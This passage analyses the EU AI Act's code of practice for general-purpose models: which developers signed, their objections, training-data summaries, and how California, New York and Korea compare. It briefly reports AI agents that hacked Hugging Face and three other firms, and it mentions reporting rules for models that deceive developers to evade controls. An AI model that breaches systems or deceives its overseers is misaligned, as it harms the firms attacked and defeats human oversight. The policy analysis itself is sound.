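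Meta seems to object to who sets the code's details and who can punish a breach, rather than to outside checks as such. In late September 2026 Meta, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan, still self-regulatory, built around independent audits and internal controls. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed the accord at a state dinner and then reportedly drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both signed the whole EU code, attended the White House event but did not sign the accord. Meta was thus willing to promise audits in a text that its own chief executive reportedly wrote and that no regulator enforces.

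### xAI's objection to the copyright chapter

On 17 July 2025 the Commission confirmed that companies could sign some chapters and not others, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out*. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, the most demanding of the three, but criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", mainly on copyright.

Much of the copyright chapter repeats what EU law already requires. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights holders' reservations, and robots.txt is a common way for a website to express one. EU copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections, and its exception for text and data mining covers only works the company has lawful access to. The chapter's rules on paywalls and robots.txt therefore add little for a company that was already following the law.

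xAI has a better case on outputs. Article 53 does not specifically mention what a model produces, yet signatories must take proportionate steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully. The contact point for complaints is also absent from the article. In the Commission's defence, a policy for complying with copyright law would be a strange one if it covered the books a company copied for training but ignored a chatbot that recited them. Whether Article 53 requires that much is a question for the courts. Google signed with a similar complaint, so at least one company thought the chapter overreached but did not think the difference was worth a refusal.

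The charge of overreach is weak against the transparency chapter, because the chapter is mainly a form for documenting a model, and annexes to the Act already list most of what the form covers. xAI did not sign this chapter, so it made no promise about how it would document its models, but the Act still requires it to document them.

xAI's choice also complicates the idea that American developers resist the code because of its safety rules. xAI accepted the testing, the security measures and the reports to the AI Office, and rejected the parts about paperwork and authors' rights.

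### What refusal has cost Meta

Meta has the same duties under the Act as Google or OpenAI, but it has to prove in its own way that it complies. It may also face more questions, because the European Commission expects to need more detail from companies in this position, including on the changes they make to a model throughout its life.

Companies that refuse to sign also get less help from the AI Office. For the first year, it offered to collaborate closely with providers, particularly signatories, so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delay. Signatories can join the taskforce on applying the code, and most have done so, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Its members may comment on guidance before the AI Office issues it. Meta can still answer public consultations, but it takes no part in the taskforce's discussions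 of what the code's vaguer terms mean in practice.

These disadvantages were small before August 2026 because the Commission could not yet impose fines. They are still hard to see. The names of companies that received the AI Office's first requests for information are not public. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55, but a company would have received those because of its model, whether or not it had signed.

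Signing hasn't kept companies out of trouble either. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing its first formal investigations, into OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face and three other firms. Both companies are full signatories. This doesn't mean that Meta was wise to refuse, because the hacking incidents are enough to explain the Commission's interest, and they would probably have drawn more questions at a company that hadn't signed.

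Meta's alternative route to compliance is not public. It may have sent the AI Office a gap analysis, which companies can do confidentially. An analysis based on the safety policy Meta had in July 2025 would have had to explain why the policy left out loss of control, the omission Papadatos pointed out. Meta's written justification for its own approach would be the most useful evidence about whether refusing to sign makes a practical difference, but only Meta and the Commission could supply it.

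### The Muse models and the open-source exemption

Meta's refusal matters more than it did in 2025 because its models have changed. Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, keeping the weights private. Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3 but still planned to release those of version 1.2.

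A developer can evidently reject the code and still offer Europeans a new AI agent. Meta brought its agent, Muse, to the EU on 7 December (Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026)). Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reports that the agent launched in September and that its paid tier will run on Muse Wonder, a model Meta released in October. Meta said the model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work, but it published no benchmarks.

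Meta's duties depend on whether the model behind a product carries systemic risk. If Muse Wonder's training passed the 10^25 threshold, Meta could still argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The first argument would be awkward because Meta says in its publicity that Muse Wonder matches its leading rivals.

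A model below the threshold may still be designated. In a preliminary FAQ on AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model that can book and pay for a hotel is more likely to attract attention on this ground than one that only answers questions about ski resorts.

Constantin wrote in October that the decision on Muse Wonder's weights would determine what Meta owed under the Act. That is true only if the model does not carry systemic risk, because the exemption for free and open-source models works like this:

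| | Closed model | Free and open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | All four duties in Article 53 | Copyright policy and training summary only |
| Systemic risk | All four duties in Article 53 and all four in Article 55 | The same eight duties |

Publishing an ordinary model's weights, architecture and usage information gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. It does not show where the training text came from or whether the company respected copyright, so the other two duties still apply.

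This trade makes much less sense for a dangerous model. Publishing the weights does not test whether a model can help somebody make a weapon, and it makes a bad release very hard to undo. Lawmakers therefore excluded models with systemic risk from the exemption, even for the documentation. Publishing the weights of Muse Wonder would not relieve Meta of any obligations under the Act, and it would make it harder for Meta to show that it had reduced the risks.

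The exemption could still help Meta with smaller models. Constantin reports that Meta has opened a 30-billion-parameter model, which it made by distillation, or training on the outputs of a larger model. This model is probably below the threshold of 10^25 operations. At six operations per parameter per token, it would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, though the compute behind the larger model's outputs may also count. If the model is below the threshold, Meta would need only the copyright policy and the training summary, provided the licence is genuinely free and open.

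Downloadable weights alone do not meet that condition. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or imposes extra conditions on companies with many users. Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so a model under similar terms would not qualify. Llama models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the Muse models came later and do not get this extension.

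### Chinese models on European servers

Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that Chinese developers also stayed out of the EU's separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta did sign. The only Chinese signatory it identifies is Lenovo, a computer maker.

European companies are using more Chinese models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into some of its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent by moving to a DeepSeek model, according to Huxiu. One reason is price, and another is the risk of losing access to American models. In June 2026 an American export order briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines need not worry that a foreign government will switch them off.

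Suppose a software firm in Munich downloads a Chinese model and uses it in a product it sells in Germany. If the Chinese developer made the weights available in the EU, it remains the model's provider and must meet the provider's duties. The Munich firm has duties only for its product, unless it retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute.

But a developer outside the EU is not the provider for such uses if it has stated clearly and unequivocally that nobody may place its model on the EU market, according to Paul, Weiss. The Commission has not specified how to make that statement, but a sentence in the licence could be enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Munich firm would then become the provider, even though it had only downloaded the model. It would have to summarise training data it had never seen and, if the model carried systemic risk, evaluate and secure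 the model. These duties would otherwise fall to a company with thousands of engineers.

It can also be hard to tell whether a Chinese model carries systemic risk. Huxiu suggests that the full set of duties applies to frontier models with 70 billion parameters or more, but the Act's threshold is based on training compute. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's success with limited computing power had prompted discussion of the threshold inside the Commission.

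In January 2025, the AI Office was closely monitoring the Chinese developer DeepSeek over government surveillance, military applications and misuse, according to an internal document described in *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The office also worried that DeepSeek might lead competitors to cut corners on safety. The duties for model providers did not yet apply, and there is no public record of a formal request to a Chinese developer since then. One may exist, because the recipients of the August 2026 requests are not public.

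The AI Office could struggle even to find somebody to answer a request. Providers of open models without systemic risk do not have to appoint a representative in the EU, so the Office may have to write to a company in Hangzhou with no legal presence in Europe. *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a January 2026 study, reports that DeepSeek grew by 960 per cent worldwide in a year when Western regulators constrained it, and treats the case as a lesson in the limits of enforcing a law abroad.

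Chinese developers also have their own reasons not to sign. Huxiu says that committing to the European market may lead China to restrict them from sending advanced weights abroad, while staying away means higher compliance costs in Europe and no say in the rules. A developer that earns little from its European downloads can tolerate those disadvantages for a long time. If the Commission eventually acted against such a developer, it could restrict new releases in the EU, but copies already on European servers would keep running, and most of the companies using them would not be providers under the Act.

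## Whether developers apply the code outside Europe

A developer that tests a new model for dangerous abilities may be following the code or continuing what it already did in 2023. Anthropic published its first safety policy that September, and its competitors followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had such a policy by December 2025. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta. In August 2024, almost a year before the code, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds.

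Some of the influence ran from the companies to the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for the EU's rules and for later laws in California and New York. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own policy, which is flattering to the company but consistent with the dates. Where a company's policy resembles the code, the code may well have been based on the policy.

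### What the policies lacked

Only practices that developers did not already follow can be credited to the code, so the gaps in their policies matter more than the overlap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for gaps in all twelve policies. Working at SaferAI, the organisation Campos founded, they adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion using the relevant passages from its policy. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

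A low score doesn't mean that a company was breaking the code, because these are not the code's own criteria. But the code sets requirements in several of the weakest areas. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified yet. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for managing risk. The study also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

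This was the case about five months after the Commission published the code. Either the signatories had changed little by then, or they had changed only the confidential frameworks they send to the AI Office. The second explanation is plausible because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office was receiving information from providers and discussing technical compliance with them in the year to August 2026.

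### Harmful manipulation, the best candidate

Developers' safety documents now cover harmful manipulation, and this is the change easiest to connect with the code. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks every signatory must assess, and California's law does not include it in its definition of catastrophic risk.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved first, adding a capability level for manipulation to its general safety framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the code came out. It credited the new version to work with experts in industry, academia and government and to lessons from earlier versions, so it may have had reasons other than the code. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* kept the manipulation level alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks, and nothing about the category is specific to Europe.

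Anthropic is a better test because it has both a voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a document meant to satisfy legal requirements, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, it listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the description on Anthropic's transparency website also included harmful manipulation. The thresholds in the voluntary policy still did not include it, although Anthropic had substantially revised that policy in February.

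The code is the most likely explanation, because if Anthropic had become worried about manipulation independently of the law, its voluntary policy would probably mention manipulation too. The evidence is weaker because both descriptions are summaries, and the December announcement may have left an item out.

OpenAI has added manipulation to its framework in less detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' policies with the code's measures, and OpenAI's April 2025 policy did not include manipulation among its tracked risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes it in wording close to the code's. But the framework calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for manipulation, though the code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm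 only for the other three.

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand. The argument has some merit, because a test can show that a model writes a persuasive political post but not that somebody is using it to run ten thousand fake accounts. The code still calls for both, and a company cannot tell whether its model has reached a tier it has not defined. The unredacted framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain tiers that the public document lacks.

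None of the three companies limits the manipulation category to models used by Europeans. If they carry out the tests, the results will apply to the same models that people use in Brazil or Japan. So far, though, the companies have only promised under the code to look for this risk, which does not by itself protect those people from it.

There is less evidence about the other four American developers. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, dated its risk framework 20 August 2025, 18 days after the duties began to apply. Meta dated version 1.1 of its framework 14 July 2025, four days after the code came out and four days before Meta announced that it would not sign. These dates do not show whether the code influenced either framework. Microsoft and Amazon had also published policies by December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft's policy mentioned a role similar to a risk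 officer without describing it in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no comparable framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

METR has since used the code as a template for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The draft is based mainly on the code's safety chapter and secondarily on existing company policies. Adoption is voluntary, and an American developer with no European customers could use it.

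### One OpenAI document for two laws

OpenAI uses its governance framework as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework it prepares under the EU code. The definitions of the four risks follow the code, while the examples of severe harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident) match California's threshold.

A single document with one set of tests and risk tiers is roughly what one would expect if the code were an anchor. But California requires publication, while the code leaves it largely to the company, so California's requirement is the more likely reason the document is public.

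Other parts of the framework apply only in Europe. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while a different OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a model's report if the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, and to consider updating its most capable models' reports every six months. It also promises to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it is not following the code, but makes no such promise about California's law. Sceptics expected companies to confine procedures like these to Europe, because doing so costs very little.

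Incident procedures are harder to attribute to the code, because California's reporting duties are at least as likely a cause. In November 2025, several months after the European duties began to apply, the Future of Life Institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Six months later OpenAI described a plan under which staff assess possible incidents, investigate their causes and then check whether any law requires a report. California's duties had begun in January 2026, and OpenAI's document uses California's term, "critical safety incidents".

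Under the plan, OpenAI could investigate an incident in Brazil just as it would one in Belgium, but it promises to report incidents only where a law or a voluntary commitment calls for it. Brazilians might therefore benefit from an investigation even if their government never hears about it.

OpenAI promises less outside evaluation than the code calls for. Its framework says only that the company "may solicit" input from experts, including independent evaluators. On a page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR have all tested its models. It connects this testing with the promises companies made in Seoul and with the G7's code of conduct. The page does not mention the EU code, which is unsurprising given its subject, but Anthropic clearly had reasons other than the code to invite outside testing.

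OpenAI published its own account of how it had aligned itself with the EU's rules, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could impose fines. It mentions years of testing before release, published reports on the company's models, a network of outside testers and a safety policy dating from 2023. It presents the new governance framework as building on that work and explaining how it fits the law. Similarly, when OpenAI signed the code, its *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* described the code as reinforcing measures the company had pioneered.

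OpenAI has an interest in saying that it was already behaving responsibly, but the older policies and reports do exist. Its July account names no model that it tested longer, protected better or held back because of the code. That omission is more telling, because a company that wanted to impress European regulators had every reason to give such an example. The only commitment OpenAI linked to a change in its products came from the separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

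### Training-data summaries

The public summary of training content is a better test of how developers respond to a requirement that only the EU imposes. Article 53 requires the summary from every provider, whether or not it signed the code, and the Commission supplies a template, so a company that fills in the template is responding to European law.

For months the largest developers did not comply with the requirement to publish a summary of their training content. Open Future noted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released important models since August 2025 without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers,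 and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not labelled a summary.

They scored the five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. The Swiss AI Initiative's document for its Apertus models did best, scoring 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's scored 33 and 25 per cent. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft said that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

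By the middle of 2026, seven providers had filed training-data summaries for eleven models, according to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. The providers included Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Maynard attributed most of the gaps to the extra time the Act gives older models. That cannot explain the missing summary for Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship at the time, which came out long after the August 2025 cutoff.

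More public summaries appeared around the date when fines became possible. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, later raised the count to 80 in its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, with 46 models still lacking one. Nine of the 80 came from Anthropic. Part of the increase reflects new models and a longer search, but the deadline very likely contributed, because the legal duty had existed for a year without prompting most of these companies to publish.

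The tracker's grades run from A+ to F. These are the grades for one prominent model from each of seven developers.

| Model and developer | Signed the transparency chapter? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google | Yes | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | Yes | C | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3, Mistral | Yes | C | C |
| Muse Spark, Meta | No | C | D+ |
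| Grok 4.5, xAI | No | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | No | D+ | D+ |

Signing the code made little visible difference to the quality of the summaries. Meta, which rejected the whole code, got the same grades as Anthropic, which signed all of it. Chinese developers have also begun to file summaries. In early August the lab had found only one, from MiniMax, but the tracker now includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Companies that do not sign the voluntary code may still respond to the binding law it supports.

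Once a summary is on the web, people outside Europe can read it too, but it may lack the details they need. In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them, and that most did not say which version of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, they had used. A novelist in Toronto could read the summary for a Claude model and still not know whether Anthropic had trained it on her website. The lab accused most providers of complying only superficially. The low grades support that, although the lab's criteria go beyond the law by also giving credit for optional information.

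### Labels everywhere, and products that arrive late

The strongest example of a developer changing a product worldwide because of the AI Act involves the EU's labelling code rather than the general-purpose code. In August 2026, after signing the labelling code, Anthropic began to put machine-readable marks on Claude's text and images for users everywhere, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. The mark in the text is an invisible watermark that survives copying and light editing. New models carry it from their launch in the EU, and Anthropic is adding it to older ones.

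This meets most of the conditions for a de facto Brussels effect. Anthropic made the change when the European rule took effect, gave compliance as its reason and extended it to customers outside the EU. But marking is more likely to be applied worldwide than model reports are, because generated text crosses borders in a way that reports do not. A paragraph generated in Chicago can appear on a website in Lyon an hour later, so a company that marked only its European users' text would miss much of the generated text that Europeans read.

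Developers can also respond to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. However, GovAI's study, which ended in May 2026, traced most regulatory delays to the GDPR and none clearly to the AI Act. Since then, Meta's agent Muse has reached the EU, about three months after its September launch. It is unclear from the delay alone which law, if any, was responsible. An agent that acts for its users handles a lot of personal data, so the GDPR applies, and a company of Meta's size also has to consider the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Companies also sometimes stagger launches for purely commercial reasons.

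Under a plan launched in May 2026, OpenAI offers its most advanced cyber models to European security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. This doesn't fit the idea that the AI Act is driving frontier models out of Europe, though the plan covers only selected organisations.

### Which measures reach people outside Europe

The table sorts the code's main measures by where developers appear to apply them. Developers can apply a measure worldwide for reasons other than the code, so the last column covers the cause separately.

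| Measure | Where it applies | What the code contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and tests for weapons and cyberattacks | Worldwide | Little, since the practice is older |
| Manipulation as a risk to assess | Worldwide at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably the main cause at Anthropic, and a plausible one at the other two |
| Public safety framework | Worldwide | Some content, but California requires publication |
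| Plan for handling incidents | Worldwide at OpenAI, with reports only where required | Shared with California at best |
| Reports to the AI Office and regular reviews of them | EU only | The direct cause |
| Oversight by the board of a European subsidiary | EU only, at OpenAI | The direct cause |
| Additional testing by outsiders | Nobody outside can tell | Unknown |
| Stronger protection of model weights, including against insiders | Nobody outside can tell | Unknown |
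| Limits on web crawling | Nobody outside can tell | Unknown |
| Decisions to delay, change or withdraw a model | Nobody outside can tell | Unknown |

Governance at Google is a borderline case. The code is demanding on governance, and Google's April 2026 framework has a governance section that covers frontier models across the company. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

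Outsiders cannot check the measures that would matter most to people in other countries. OpenAI says it screens staff and restricts what its models can connect to, and Anthropic says its crawler respects robots.txt. Both statements are consistent with the code, but neither shows what the company would have done without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists. If a developer held a model back for a month after a worrying test, the AI Office might learn the reason from the model report, but customers in other countries would see only a later launch date.

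## Whether other governments have followed

A government can write duties similar to the code's into its own law rather than wait for developers to apply the code abroad. CEPA's claim that few governments had copied the AI Act concerned the whole Act, so Schwab and colleagues provide a better test of whether governments have copied its rules on model developers. They read the rules of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision, as they stood on 30 July 2026.

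### Much activity, little binding law

The twenty are the EU itself, France, Germany, the UK, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. None of them hosts a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The researchers looked for provisions on four subjects:

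- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models, or checking what companies claim about them;
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

The paper identifies 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and concludes that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Most governments address the same subjects in similar terms, and fifteen or sixteen of the twenty (the paper gives both figures) cover at least three of the four subjects. They differ in what happens to people who ignore the rules. Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

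The researchers counted 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, six of them in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and most name a kind of test without defining what counts as a pass. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. South Korea may be the only exception, because the body of the paper counts Article 30 of the country's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model.

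Governments that borrowed from the Act mostly borrowed its rules on products. According to Schwab and colleagues, drafters outside Korea adopted the category of high-risk systems, but none adopted the separate classification for general-purpose models by name. One reason may be that these governments can enforce rules much more easily against a local bank or hospital that uses a model than against a developer in California. Schwab and colleagues accept that many of these governments may have chosen to regulate the use of AI, rather than simply failed to regulate models.

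The study has several limits. It leaves out the United States and China, and the researchers did not choose the other countries at random. They drew their four subjects partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They recorded what the documents require, not what people do. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although none of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law.

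A second survey with a different sample found a similar weakness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by researchers at Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries as of 31 August. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### California, New York and the code

The foreign rules most similar to the code are American state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures in all nine frameworks it examined, including the code's safety chapter and six state bills. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them, though the details differ a good deal.

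| | EU code and the Act behind it | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Company size | No revenue threshold | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Heavier duties for large developers |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary if necessary | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it |
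| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | Same as California |
| First incident report | Two to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

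The revenue figure for California comes from MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, and the New York penalty comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations must meet the full set of duties in the EU unless it persuades the Commission otherwise, but neither state law covers the model. The European rules also cover more kinds of harm. CSIS notes that the state bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control. The bills set a high threshold of deaths or damage for a catastrophe.

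The penalties differ even more, because only the European maximum rises with a developer's turnover. However, the states have stricter publication rules, which require large developers to publish their frameworks.

Illinois has since gone further than California and New York, where lawmakers considered requiring independent audits but dropped the requirement. The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to KPMG. An audit differs from an evaluation, since the auditor may only check that a company did what it promised in its framework.

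### Which incidents count

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines, because the deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the definition. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the AI Act and SB 53. It also proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and tests them on ten cases, including a state-sponsored cyberattack and an alleged plot to use ricin.

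Researchers have found that the incident-reporting rules in California's law and the EU's AI Act usually apply only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights becomes a "critical safety incident" only once it has led to harm such as death or injury. The developer may never learn of that harm, because the stolen model would be running on somebody else's computers. The AI Act's definition has much the same weakness. The code's five-day reporting deadline does cover stolen weights, so a signatory would have to tell the EU about a theft that it might not have to report in California.

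California's law covers deception better. It may require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues found no other reporting requirement in the two laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm.

The laws also have opposite problems in how they define severity. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is easy to apply but high, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people could fall below it. The AI Act covers far more because it counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer would first have to work out which laws those are and how a breach would appear in its data.

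Neither law requires companies to add up small incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite xAI's Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour of people who had not consented. One such image might count as a moderate harm, but millions are plainly a severe one. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause, so European lawmakers had a model to follow.

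*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that New York's final RAISE Act adopts California's definition, replacing an earlier version with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York's definition therefore has the same strengths and gaps as California's.

### Where the American laws came from

The timing makes European influence on SB 53 possible. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Californian law that September. Californian lawmakers also amended the bill in July to require outside evaluators, then removed the requirement before the final vote. But an expert report commissioned by Newsom had already recommended outside evaluation in June, so the amendment can be explained without European influence.

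The rest of the documented history is also mostly American. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the bill to SB 1047, a stricter proposal that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and to the expert group he convened afterwards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and set fines of up to 30 per cent of a model's computing costs for repeated violations. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in the state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

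New York's borrowing from California is well documented. Lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this by aligning it with California's SB 53, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws also have matching definitions. No comparable evidence links either state law to the EU code.

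CSIS calls the overlap between jurisdictions a "complex coevolution" of governments and companies. It observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that resembled existing industry practice. Since the code's drafters also drew on company policies, California and the EU could have written similar rules without either copying the other.

There is some influence in the other direction too, since Europeans can read OpenAI's safety framework partly because of a law passed in Sacramento.

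### Whether the state laws will last

California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government has been trying to block such laws for more than a year. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

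Two drafts in 2026 would have Congress do so. In June, the House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed barring states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

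The Senate's September draft would override state AI laws, but it would also give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The EU code has no such approval step, so an American law could become stricter than the European one on this point.

Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though they think a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are now possible. CSIS reports that the measures the states have in common are already inspiring a federal bill. If a federal bill passes, it will probably draw most directly on California's measures.

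### South Korea, Brazil and the bills that stalled

South Korea is the best example of partial copying. It borrows some European language and is the only jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample, apart from the EU, that ties duties to a property of the model itself. But Korea sets the compute threshold at 10^26, and reaching it does not create a presumption that a model is covered. The model must also be state of the art and have a severe potential impact.

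Korea's law thus resembles the European rules in structure but uses the American compute threshold. It lists none of the catastrophic risks that the code's signatories must assess, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In the summer of 2026, however, the government was consulting on a further rule for operators of the largest models.

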